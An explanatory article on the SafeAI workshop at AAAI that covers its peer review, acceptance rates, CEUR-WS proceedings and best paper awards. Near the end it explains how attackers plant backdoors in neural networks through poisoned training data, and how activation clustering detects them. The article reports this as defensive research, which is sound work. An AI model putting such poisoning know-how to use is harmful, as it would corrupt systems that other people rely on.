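# Peer review, proceedings and best paper awards at SafeAI, the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety

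## How SafeAI receives, reviews and accepts papers

SafeAI, the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, was a series of research meetings on building AI systems that people can trust not to cause harm. It ran five times between 2019 and 2023, always alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main conferences in the field. A committee of researchers reviewed the papers that other researchers submitted, and most of the accepted papers appeared on CEUR-WS, a free online publisher of workshop proceedings.

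An AAAI workshop is a small meeting attached to the main conference. In its call for 2027 proposals, AAAI (2026) describes an informal gathering of roughly 25 to 65 people, typically lasting a day. The organisers write the call for papers, choose who takes part and settle the format, while AAAI provides the rooms and sets the dates. AAAI does not publish workshop papers. The SafeAI chairs therefore set most of the rules below themselves, and some other workshops at the same conference worked differently.

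### The five editions

The first edition took place in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 and the second in New York on 7 February 2020. The third was held online on 8 February 2021 because of the pandemic. SafeAI's call for the fourth edition listed Vancouver as the venue, but that edition was also held online, over a day and a half from 28 February 2022. The fifth took place in Washington DC on 13 and 14 February 2023.

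Five researchers chaired the first edition: Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French public research institute; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge; Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool; José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València; and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Xin Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and John McDermid of York joined them in 2020. Gabriel Pedroza, also of CEA LIST, joined for 2022 and Andreas Theodorou of Umeå University for 2023. Espinoza and Ó hÉigeartaigh had stepped down as chairs by then.

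The chairs wanted to bring together safety engineers and people worried about far more capable AI. SafeAI's first call for papers reflects this aim, listing runtime monitoring and safety certification alongside reward hacking (a system scoring well on its stated goal in a way its designers did not want) and corrigibility (whether people can still correct the system or switch it off).

SafeAI seems to have stopped after the 2023 workshop in Washington. That is the latest edition listed on its home page, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, which shows no sign of a return in 2026 or 2027. AAAI's workshop lists for 2024 and 2025 don't include SafeAI either, but both skip some workshop numbers, so its absence from them isn't proof.

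Two other workshops have similar names. AISafety meets at IJCAI, another large AI conference, and the eight chairs of SafeAI 2020 also edited AISafety's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020*. The Safe AI workshop at UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, has different organisers.

### What authors could send

Authors could choose from three formats. Full technical papers were 6 to 8 pages long. Technical talks needed only an abstract of up to one page. Position papers, which argue for a view and don't need new results, were 2 to 4 pages long in the first two calls and 4 to 6 pages in the 2022 call, so a six-page manuscript could by then be submitted as either a position paper or a full technical paper. SafeAI's home pages for 2021 and 2023 list the same three formats without page limits.

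For the 2020 edition, the chairs asked for position papers on general topics and also on the "AI Safety Landscape", a project that SafeAI's call describes as an attempt to map the field's needs, challenges and current practice. The project had begun a few months earlier at AISafety 2019, which the chairs called a "sister" workshop.

None of the calls has a "short paper" category, although the term appears throughout the proceedings. The closest is the 2019 call, in which the chairs described position papers as short. Short papers in the proceedings were mostly posters, which the committee considered good enough for a brief presentation but not for a main session. In 2019 the committee accepted ten submissions "as short papers for a poster presentation", according to Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019), in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*, and SafeAI's *Proceedings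 of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) has a section of "Short Poster Papers". In 2021 the chairs again printed most of the posters as short papers. A short paper in a SafeAI volume may therefore have been submitted as a full paper.

### From submission to decision

Authors registered an abstract, then uploaded the manuscript as a PDF four to seven days later. They submitted both through EasyChair, a web system that many conferences use to collect papers and send them to reviewers. The manuscript had to follow AAAI's two-column layout, so a paper written for the main conference needed little reformatting.

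SafeAI's 2020 call welcomed papers that AAAI had just rejected and invited authors to attach their AAAI reviews. This was sensible because a workshop reviewer with little time could see what earlier reviewers had objected to and whether the authors had dealt with it. However, seeing the earlier verdict could also bias the new reviewer towards it. The 2022 call has no such invitation, although AISafety made the same offer that year to authors rejected by its own host conference.

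A program committee of invited researchers reviewed the papers. According to the calls for papers, each submission would have two to three reviewers, and the chairs afterwards reported "at least two". In *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) thanked 55 committee members, themselves included, and three additional reviewers. With two reviews for each of the 44 submissions, an even split would have given each reviewer fewer than two papers. The list included people from universities, car makers, chip companies and AI laboratories, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind.

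Reviewers had only 18 days between the final paper deadline and the decisions for the 2020 edition, 21 days for 2021 and 19 days for 2022, even after the decision dates were postponed each year. This is partly due to AAAI's calendar. In its call for the 2027 workshops, AAAI allows 12 days between the two dates and acknowledges that the times are "often quite short".

The committee then accepted a submission as a full paper, a talk or a poster, or rejected it. Authors had roughly two to three weeks to prepare the final version for the proceedings, and could opt out of the proceedings. The timetables in the calls include no stage for authors to answer reviewers before the decision or for reviewers to check the revised text. Journals normally include both. Acceptance meant that two or three people had read the paper once, fairly quickly, and that the committee had then found it worth discussing.

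### Single-blind review and the WSDM experiment

SafeAI used single-blind review, in which reviewers saw the authors' names but authors did not see the reviewers'. The chairs also accepted anonymised manuscripts, so authors who thought their names might count against them could leave them off. For fairness, the organisers of a 2024 AAAI workshop on AI for education required double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not see each other's names.

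The best-known evidence on how authors' names affect reviewers in computer science comes from a controlled experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin ran the experiment and described it in *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017). Four committee members reviewed each paper, two from a pool that could see names and affiliations and two from a pool that could not. The pools stayed separate from the time reviewers bid for the papers they wanted until they entered their scores.

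Reviewers who could see authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers than reviewers who could not, and their bids favoured papers from top universities and companies. When they reviewed papers, seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by an estimated 1.63 for a famous author, 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company. A 20% chance of a favourable review would therefore rise to about 29% for a paper with a famous author, and to about 34% for one from a top company.

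The direction of the WSDM result is quite plausible, but the exact multipliers deserve less trust. Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh argued in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) that the statistical test behind them can report bias where there is none. If famous authors also write better papers, and blinded reviewers' scores measure quality only roughly, some of the difference in quality can look like favouritism. They also objected to letting reviewers bid with authors' names in view, because the same paper may then get different kinds of reviewer from the two pools.

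There are also reasonable arguments for letting reviewers see authors' names. Anonymity often fails in a small field, where a reviewer can recognise a project from its references or has already seen the preprint. A reviewer who knows the authors can spot a conflict of interest and step aside, or notice that the same group has published nearly the same paper elsewhere. SafeAI's chairs also asked for lessons from industry, and a report on a particular company's braking system is much less useful once the authors have removed everything that identifies the company. Talk proposals could not be anonymous because they had to include a short biography of the speaker.

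That last argument applies to talks, though, and hardly to full papers. Optional anonymity is also a weak remedy, because well-known authors have no reason to use it, and reviewers may guess that an anonymous manuscript comes from someone less known. WSDM accepted only 15.6% of its submissions while SafeAI accepted more than half in some form, so at SafeAI a famous name would probably have helped a paper move from the poster list to a main session more often than it saved one from rejection. Outsiders cannot check this, because the chairs' reports include neither review scores nor a count of anonymised submissions. Even so, double-blind review for full papers, with names kept for talks, seems better on this evidence.

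### Chairs among the authors

Reviewers could see authors' names, and some authors were also workshop organisers. The 2019 programme, as listed by CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, includes a session paper that Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with two colleagues while both were chairs. The same two had a poster in 2021 on how AI agents cause unwanted side effects. In 2022 Huang co-authored a session paper, and Espinoza and Pedroza each co-authored a poster. Pedroza was an author again in 2023.

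This is not unusual for a specialised workshop. The people who know enough to organise one are active in the field, and banning their papers would exclude some good work. Committee members submitted papers too. Russell sat on the 2023 committee and co-authored a paper in the opening session. The important questions are whether chairs can identify or influence the reviewers of their own papers, and whether someone else decides on those papers.

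Neither Espinoza and colleagues, in their 2021 preface, nor Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*, described how they handled conflicts of interest. They may well have handled them properly, as EasyChair lets organisers exclude a committee member from the discussion of a particular paper. But the 2021 chairs listed themselves among the reviewers in a year when two of them had a submission under review, and they could have added a sentence explaining who decided on that submission.

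### How many papers got in

The chairs reported acceptance figures every year. The figures for 2021 and 2023 are in the prefaces, and those for 2019 are in the report by Barash and colleagues. The figures for the other two years are in AAAI's later collections of workshop reports. *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program* (Bang, Barash and colleagues, 2020) covers 2020, and the collection by Aha, Alderucci and colleagues covers 2022.

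| Edition | Submissions | Full papers | Talks | Posters | Full-paper acceptance rate | Overall acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 33 | 12 | none counted | 10 | 36% (printed as 39%) | 67% (calculated) |
| 2020 | 45 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 29% | 67% |
| 2021 | 44 | 13 | 1 | 11 | 29.5% | 56.8% |
| 2022 | 53 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 34.0% | 62.3% |
| 2023 | 48 | 17 | none reported | 11 | 35% | 58% |

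In 2021, for example, the chairs calculated the acceptance rate for full papers by dividing the 13 full papers by all 44 submissions, which gives 29.5%. For the overall rate, they also counted the talk and the 11 posters, which gives 25 out of 44, or 56.8%.

The first figure, 29.5%, understates the acceptance rate for full papers if any of the 44 submissions were position papers or talk proposals, which were not considered as full technical papers. The 44 include both, but the chairs did not say how many of each they received. If 34 had been full papers, for example, the rate would have been 13 out of 34, or 38%. The true rate could not be lower than 29.5%, as long as all 13 accepted papers were submitted as full papers.

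Two entries in the table contain small discrepancies that do not change the overall pattern. For 2019, Barash and colleagues report 12 accepted papers out of 33 and a rate of 39%, but 12 out of 33 is 36%. Thirteen papers would make 39%, and the volume has a separate heading for an invited talk, so the chairs may have included that contribution in the percentage but not in the count of 12. For 2022, the chairs reported 18 full papers, but SafeAI's programme for that year has only 16 in its technical sessions. Withdrawals after acceptance could explain the difference.

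Over its five editions, SafeAI accepted 138 of 223 submissions (62%) in some form, including 73 (about a third) as full papers for the main sessions. The rate for full papers was close to the acceptance rates of two other AAAI workshops. The 2022 workshop on AI for transportation accepted 23 of 71 submissions, and the 2019 workshop on games and simulations accepted 7 of 20. A 2020 workshop on AI and connected devices accepted half of its 24. Because SafeAI also accepted posters, it was considerably easier to get into overall, and "accepted at SafeAI" on a list of publications does not necessarily mean a full paper.

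### Criticism in the room

Accepted papers were critiqued again at the workshop. Sessions usually grouped three or four papers on a related theme, and occasionally two. Each presenter had ten minutes. A discussant, a researcher assigned to read the session's papers beforehand, then gave a spoken critical review, and a session chair led a closing debate among presenters, discussants and audience. Poster presenters had two minutes each in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 the 11 posters seem to have become the programme's five-minute "short presentations", since those sessions contain exactly 11 papers and the remaining sessions contain the 17 full papers.

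In their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, the chairs (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) warned that it was probably possible to "harshly criticise any paper here today", because with so many disciplines present, every author was likely to have missed something that mattered to somebody else. They still asked people to be critical, but constructively.

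The 2022 programme names the discussants, usually two to a session. Several were also authors. Peter He and Borja G. León, who had a joint paper on safe reinforcement learning in the fourth session, each served as a discussant in an earlier session. Huang was a discussant in the session that included a paper he had co-authored, though the second discussant, Castillo-Effen, could presumably discuss that paper. If talks again lasted ten minutes, the first session had 25 minutes left to discuss three papers, and the second had five minutes for two.

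Open critique by discussants makes up for some of what a quick written review misses, and everyone can hear the objection and the reply. In at least some years, however, it came too late to improve the published papers. CEUR-WS put the 2019 volume online a week before the Honolulu meeting, and the 2022 volume appeared 13 days before the first session.

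## How the papers are published on CEUR-WS

The SafeAI chairs published the papers from all five editions on CEUR-WS. AAAI said in its call for proposals for the 2025 workshops that it no longer issues technical reports for workshops or puts their papers in its digital library, and that organisers are free to publish elsewhere.

Manfred Jeusfeld founded CEUR-WS in 1995 at RWTH Aachen, a German university. Academics run it in their spare time, and authors, editors and readers pay nothing. It has published more than 4,000 volumes. In September 2025 Jeusfeld announced that the German Informatics Society (GI) would replace RWTH Aachen as its host. CEUR-WS's *Imprint* now names GI, although the home page, *CEUR Workshop Proceedings*, still named RWTH Aachen in early 2026.

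CEUR-WS can be free partly because workshop organisers do most of the work. They collect signed agreements from the authors, assemble the files and write the web page that lists the papers. If they make few or no errors, a CEUR-WS volunteer needs only 15 to 30 minutes to publish the volume, according to Jeusfeld (2019).

Each volume has a number and a URN, a persistent identifier for online documents. The series shares one ISSN, the kind of number that identifies a journal. In a talk, CEUR-WS (2019) described "loose alliances" with the German National Library for the URNs and with dblp, a free bibliography of computer science, for indexing. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2021* lists that year's papers under their session headings. Scopus, a commercial citation database, has a record for the 2021 preface by Espinoza and colleagues. According to CEUR-WS's timeline, the company behind Web of Science, a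 rival database, announced in December 2025 that it may index some CEUR-WS volumes.

### The five volumes

The workshop chairs edited every SafeAI volume.

| Edition | Volume | Editors | Workshop began | Sent to CEUR-WS | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2301 | Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huang, Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen | 27 January | 2 January | 20 January |
| 2020 | 2560 | Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Chen, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Huang, Castillo-Effen, Mallah, McDermid | 7 February | 27 February | 27 February |
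| 2021 | 2808 | Espinoza, McDermid, Huang, Castillo-Effen, Chen, Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Mallah | 8 February | 22 January | 7 February |
| 2022 | 3087 | Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo, Chen, Huang, Espinoza, Castillo-Effen, McDermid, Mallah, Ó hÉigeartaigh | 28 February | 1 February | 15 February |
| 2023 | 3381 | Pedroza, Huang, Chen, Theodorou, Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen, Mallah, McDermid | 13 February | 27 March | 28 April |

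In three of the five years, the papers were online before they were discussed at the workshop. Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues (2021) published *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021* one day before the meeting. The 2019 volume of SafeAI and *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* by Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) also appeared beforehand. The 2021 and 2022 calls both set a deadline of 15 December for final versions, so authors had finished writing much earlier. The chairs of SafeAI (2021) again invited people to criticise the papers in their opening slides for 2021, and a later slide gave their location on CEUR-WS.

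Those discussions could not change the published text, because CEUR-WS never edits papers after publication. Jeusfeld (2014) calls this principle "persistency" in *CEUR-WS.org Core Values*. Under its current publishing rules, CEUR-WS (2019) gives editors two working days to correct misspelt names, titles and affiliations. It refuses improved versions of a paper, even if the editors uploaded the wrong file.

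The other two volumes were submitted after their workshops. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) submitted *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* 20 days after the New York meeting, and Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) submitted *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023* about six weeks after the Washington meeting. Authors could in principle have revised their papers in between, but it is unclear whether any did.

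Publishing the papers before the workshop lets people read them before debating them. The chairs could have allowed both this and later revisions by circulating drafts before the meeting and submitting the volume a month after it. CEUR-WS now accepts volumes up to two years after an event.

### Copyright and licences

SafeAI authors keep the copyright in their papers. In the calls for 2021 and 2022, the chairs specified a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, which allows anyone to copy, adapt or sell a paper as long as they credit the authors.

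SafeAI's first volume came out in January 2019, before CEUR-WS adopted CC BY 4.0 for new volumes on 1 August that year, and the change didn't apply to existing volumes. Under the earlier rules, the standard notice allowed copying only "for private and academic purposes", though editors could already choose a CC BY notice for the papers instead, because CEUR-WS was planning the change. Anyone who wants to reuse a 2019 paper commercially should therefore look for a notice in the paper itself and, if it doesn't mention CC BY, ask the authors. The volume's web page mentions a Creative Commons licence, CC0, but it covers only bibliographic data such as titles and authors' names.

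CEUR-WS's current rules also contain a sentence that allows only academic and private use of anything on the site. This contradicts CC BY 4.0 and is probably left over from the older rules. For volumes from 2020 onwards, the licence notice in the paper is more reliable than this sentence.

### Is CEUR-WS like arXiv?

In its 2021 and 2022 calls, SafeAI described CEUR-WS as "archival", meaning that nobody can remove a paper once it is published, and as "similar to arxiv", the server where researchers post papers without peer review. Authors who didn't want this could keep their accepted papers out of the proceedings.

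CEUR-WS and arXiv are similar in access and ownership. Both are free to read, and on both, authors keep their copyright but cannot remove a paper. However, CEUR-WS only publishes proceedings that a program committee has peer-reviewed, while arXiv's moderators do not peer-review papers. Authors can also post a corrected version on arXiv at any time, but not on CEUR-WS.

This matters most to authors who hope to publish a longer version in a journal. Many journals accept work already posted on arXiv, but a peer-reviewed paper in a numbered volume looks much more like an earlier publication. CEUR-WS warns that republishing one of its papers elsewhere, although lawful, could count as self-plagiarism or double publication. The chairs' comparison was therefore a little too reassuring, and opting out was safer for anyone planning a journal version.

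A workshop today might not be able to offer this opt-out, because CEUR-WS's current rules require every accepted paper to appear in the volume. The rules for the 2019 volume had no such requirement, and CEUR-WS does not say when it was added, so SafeAI may well have complied with the rules throughout. Because of the opt-out, the five volumes are not a complete list of accepted papers.

### What CEUR-WS checks

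CEUR-WS relies on a volume's editors to assess its scientific quality, and checks only formal conditions itself after they submit the volume. A volume needs at least six papers and 40 pages, at least one editor with a PhD, and a majority of papers in English. Paper submission has to be open to everyone, so a research project can't simply publish its own members' work. A short paper needs at least five "standard" pages of 2,500 characters each, and a regular paper needs ten. Five standard pages are probably about two full pages in AAAI's dense two-column layout.

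Peer review is also on the list, but CEUR-WS does not ask editors to send in the reviews. Editors must make public who was on the committee and how it selected papers. Outsiders can then judge whether the committee looks competent, but not how carefully it read a particular paper. At SafeAI, the chairs and their reviewers assure the quality of the papers, and publication on CEUR-WS adds very little to that assurance.

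CEUR-WS has since become stricter. Until July 2019 it asked for a committee of "scholars", and it now asks for well-known international scholars. Its current agreement with editors also limits any one institution to 25% of the committee and 33% of the papers, and each organiser to one paper per volume (CEUR-WS, 2026). None of these limits existed when SafeAI published its first volume. CEUR-WS doesn't say when it introduced them, so they may have applied to later volumes.

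SafeAI would probably have had little trouble meeting these limits. Its 2021 committee was large and varied, and the first limit would have allowed 13 members from a single institution. The limit of one paper per organiser would matter more, although none of the cases described earlier involves a chair with two papers in the same year.

CEUR-WS doesn't always enforce its rule against virtual events. Its rules excluded proceedings of such events both before and after August 2019, yet it published the 2021 and 2022 SafeAI volumes, which give the location as "Virtual". It probably did so because of the pandemic, as it also relaxed its requirement for ink signatures in March 2020. But in February 2026 it published the proceedings of another virtual workshop, held in December 2025. The current agreement has an optional page where editors can explain why they don't meet a condition.

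Organisers who reused SafeAI's 2022 call today would have to change at least two things. SafeAI asked for AAAI's page layout, but CEUR-WS now requires its own. Authors must also declare how they used generative AI, naming each tool and what it contributed. CEUR-WS's AI policy took effect on 1 January 2025, and the declaration became compulsory that June. Authors may use the tools to correct grammar or translate, but not to write whole paragraphs, and they may use generated images only if the paper is about image generation. SafeAI's last volume appeared two years before the declaration became compulsory, so the lack of one in a SafeAI paper doesn't show whether its authors used such tools.

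### Indexing, posters and short papers

Jeusfeld thinks CEUR-WS should be even stricter. In a post on the CEUR-WS blog on 24 September 2025, he described the quality of its more than 250 volumes a year as "diverse" and proposed publishing fewer, better ones. He objected to workshops that advertise indexing in Scopus or dblp in their calls for papers, because he thinks people should come for the discussion. He also wanted CEUR-WS to reject workshops with very broad topics and to be critical of poster proceedings, because he thinks poster sessions leave too little time to discuss new ideas. He presented these as personal thoughts and asked readers whether he was being too extreme.

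SafeAI's 2021 and 2022 calls don't mention indexing, so the complaint about it does not apply to them. The other two complaints fit better. Each call lists 18 topics, from safety certification to artificial general intelligence, although the workshop's purpose was to bring such distant subjects together. SafeAI also published posters, some of which had only two-minute slots at the workshop.

Two minutes is too short to discuss a new idea, but that is a better argument for longer poster sessions than for leaving posters out of the proceedings. People who have heard only a two-minute summary need a few printed pages to find out what was done and to check it. Jeusfeld himself accepts that workshops should present research that is not yet fully developed, and that this is especially valuable in computer science because the technology changes quickly. Other researchers can use a small negative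 result or an early warning about a safety method even if it never becomes a journal article.

A stronger objection to publishing short work is that readers can mistake a poster for a full paper once it is indexed. Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre, lists even the 2021 preface, which only summarises the workshop, as a "conference article" on its research portal. To prevent such confusion, CEUR-WS requires editors to label papers that are not regular ones, which SafeAI did with separate headings for its posters and short presentations. Clear labels seem better than excluding short work, provided that people who cite it or list it on a CV keep the label.

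### How permanent is permanent?

The chairs told authors that nobody could remove a paper from CEUR-WS after publication. Authors have no general right to demand removal, but CEUR-WS does not promise to keep papers online permanently. In a statement that Jeusfeld last revised in October 2025, CEUR-WS (2008) says that volumes stay online for an "undetermined time" and lists four reasons why one might disappear: the editors failed to obtain the rights, someone committed plagiarism or misused generative AI, CEUR-WS ran out of money or volunteers, or a disk failed.

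Plagiarism is the most awkward of these for a workshop that seems to have ended. If CEUR-WS discovers a plagiarised paper and cannot reach the editors, it may take down the whole volume, including papers that were not plagiarised. SafeAI authors therefore still depend on the former chairs to answer their email. The 2019 volume, which is still online, had even less protection at first because the rules at the time let editors delete their own volumes.

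CEUR-WS describes long-term archiving as a job for libraries. TIB, the German national library for science and technology in Hannover, began archiving CEUR-WS volumes in November 2019. The archive is closed to the public, but TIB also keeps an open copy of newer volumes, each as a single PDF (Jeusfeld, 2019, *Long-term archival by TIB Hannover*). SafeAI's first volume is older than this arrangement, so it may not have an open copy there. CEUR-WS also allows authors to back up the published version of their paper on a personal website or in their university's repository.

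## The best paper awards and the winning papers

SafeAI gave a best paper award at each of its five editions. Two papers shared it in 2020, so there are six winners. The prize was a certificate.

### How SafeAI chose the winners

From 2020, the program committee picked the candidates, and a vote during the workshop decided between them. In 2020 there were five candidates, and everyone at the workshop could vote in an online poll. The chairs, Espinoza and colleagues, put the code for the poll in their opening slides. From 2021, the candidates were the papers with the best review scores. Participants voted again in 2021, and Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues showed the code at the start and end of the day (*The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, 2021).

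In 2022 the workshop chairs took over the decision, according to SafeAI's *Best Paper Award* page for that year. The opening slides by Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), in *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, accordingly mention the award but have no voting code. The chairs voted again in 2023. Neither year's award page explains the change.

It is unclear who voted in 2019. CSER lists the winner and the four other candidates without describing the procedure:

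- Peter Eckersley's invited talk on why a very general AI should not have a utility function, a single numerical goal to maximise
- Alec Banks and Rob Ashmore on requirements assurance in machine learning
- Shih-Yun Lo, Shani Alkoby and Peter Stone on robots that plan their movements around people
- José Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the characteristics of AI systems that matter for safety

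Organisers don't normally put invited talks through peer review, so review scores may not have decided the 2019 shortlist. Two of that year's chairs also co-wrote the last candidate. For later years, the text of SafeAI's award pages names the winners but not the other candidates.

Participants are good judges of whether a talk was clear and whether the work would be useful to people like them, but they are less able to judge whether the experiments were sound. In 2020 the proceedings came out after the workshop, so most voters had probably only heard the talks. Authors could presumably vote too, and at a meeting of a few dozen people a team of six has a real advantage over a team of three.

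The chairs knew the field and could compare a talk with the written paper. But there were only nine chairs in 2022 and eight in 2023, so one or two votes could decide the result. Some also had their own papers in the programme. The chairs took the talks into account too, since the 2023 award was for the "paper and presentation", according to SafeAI's *Best Paper Award* page for that year. Chairs seem the better voters for a research prize, as long as they take no part in judging their own papers.

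Voters could choose only from the committee's shortlist. Each paper had two or three reviewers, so one generous reviewer could determine whether a paper was shortlisted.

| Edition | Winning paper | Authors | Institutions | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Detecting backdoor attacks by activation clustering | Chen, Carvalho, Baracaldo, Ludwig, Edwards, Lee, Molloy, Srivastava | IBM Research | Unknown |
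| 2020 | Benchmarking uncertainty estimation with safety-related metrics | Henne, Schwaiger, Roscher, Weiss | Fraunhofer IKS | Participants |
| 2020 | PURSS, on perceptual uncertainty in automated driving | Salay, Czarnecki, Elli, Alvarez, Sedwards, Weast | University of Waterloo, Intel | Participants |
| 2021 | Evaluating crash prediction networks in a driving simulator | Nair, Shafaei, Auge, Knoll | Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, Technical University of Munich | Participants |
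| 2022 | Safer reinforcement learning with latent shielding | He, León, Belardinelli | Imperial College London, University College London, Apricity | Chairs |
| 2023 | Comparing CPU-based robustness verifiers | König, Bosman, Hoos, van Rijn | Leiden University, RWTH Aachen, University of British Columbia | Chairs |

### Finding poisoned training data

Companies often train neural networks on data they did not collect, such as customer reviews or pictures labelled by crowdworkers. An attacker who can slip examples into that data can plant a backdoor, which makes the network give wrong outputs only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, give the example of a stop sign with a sticker on it. If the attacker adds pictures of such signs to the training data and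 labels them as speed limit signs, the network learns to classify any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because the test pictures don't include signs with the sticker.

Some earlier defences needed a large set of data known to be clean, 10,000 to 60,000 images for a simple task like reading handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues wanted to do without one. They reasoned that a poisoned network gives a real speed-limit sign and a doctored stop sign the same label for different reasons. With the real sign it picks up features of speed limits, and with the doctored one it picks up features of a stop sign plus the sticker. This difference should be visible in the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for each input. Their method has six steps:

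1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort the examples by label and treat each label separately.
4. Compress each example's activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are hundreds or thousands of dimensions.
5. Split the examples into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each example to the nearest group centre.
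6. Work out whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data. The most reliable check was to train a new network without one of the groups and then use it to classify that group. The group counts as poisoned if *l*/*p* is below 1, where *l* is the number of its examples that get their original label and *p* is the number that get the most common other label. For the digit 0, the new network gave 1% of the poisoned group its original label and assigned 90% to the digit it really came from, a ratio of about 0.01, compared with about 15 for clean zeros. Across the ten classes tested, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned data and at least 3.5 for clean data, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

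Two other checks take less computation because they avoid the retraining, but they are less reliable. One is based on group size, since clean data usually splits more evenly than poisoned data. The other uses the silhouette score, which measures how neatly the data falls into two groups. Neither worked well on a class of assorted warning signs. The poisoned class split 29 to 71, close to the 30 to 70 split of two clean classes of digits. The silhouette score for the warning signs was 0.09 with or without the poison.

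In the main test, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits. Activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was an odd signature at the end of the text. Its accuracy also stayed at about 99.9% or better when they merged several digits into one class or took the poison from several sources, which might have made clustering harder.

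They then repaired a digit classifier by correcting the labels of the poisoned examples and continuing the training. This took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data. Error rates on a mix of clean and poisoned images fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

These near-perfect scores come from fairly easy conditions. The triggers were conspicuous, there were many poisoned examples, and nobody had designed the attack to evade this defence. Chen and colleagues thought evasion would be difficult for an attacker who controls only the data, but left the question open. Poisoned and clean examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel, according to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). The method also requires the training data,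 so it can't help someone who has only the finished model.

### Allowing for uncertainty

Both winners in 2020 dealt with accidental errors. An image classifier usually reports a confidence with each answer, and a system could ignore answers whose confidence is too low. That is safe only if the classifier is rarely wrong when its reported confidence is high. Henne, Schwaiger and Roscher, together with Gereon Weiss, compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on three common image datasets. They measured how much error remained among the high-confidence answers and how much performance the system lost by ignoring the rest.

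If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, and a strict confidence threshold leaves 875 right answers and 5 wrong ones, the threshold has removed 45 of the 50 errors but also 75 correct answers. Two methods greatly reduced the remaining error while losing a moderate number of correct answers: deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, and learned confidence, which trains a network to estimate its own reliability.

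These measures suit safety work better than average accuracy, because a system can fall back on something else when the classifier is unsure but gets no warning when the classifier is confident and wrong. Which measures suit networks that predict quantities, such as distances, is still an open question. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) argues that uncertainty estimates see limited use in safety-critical applications partly because it is hard to check how good they are.

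The other 2020 winner was about how a car should handle such uncertainty. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal rules for automated driving. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front, based on both cars' speeds, the reaction time and how hard each car can brake. But a car that overestimates the gap by five metres can follow the rule and still be too close.

*PURSS*, by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, proposed accounting for perception errors in RSS. It builds on a position paper by Czarnecki and Salay (2019), *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, which suggested using perceptual uncertainty as the measure for setting safety requirements and identified what influences it when a car's perception relies on machine learning. In his slides on the project, Czarnecki counts wrong classifications, under-classifications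 and errors in quantities as perceptual uncertainty, and lists sensor noise and gaps in the training data among the influences. PURSS connects this uncertainty to the requirements that perception has to meet.

PURSS was an early step, as the word "towards" in its full title suggests. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) later presented a quantitative version, in which the car keeps a safety margin large enough that the probability of needing a larger one stays below a chosen limit. The drawback is that a car with poor perception has to drive very cautiously.

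### Checking an action before taking it

The winners in 2021 and 2022 both tried to predict whether an action would end badly and to step in beforehand. At the first SafeAI, *Monitoring Safety of Autonomous Vehicles with Crash Prediction Network* (Nair, Shafaei and colleagues, 2019) proposed a network that watches an automated car's decisions. Two years later, *An Evaluation of “Crash Prediction Networks” (CPN) for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, also by Nair, Shafaei and colleagues, tested the idea in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

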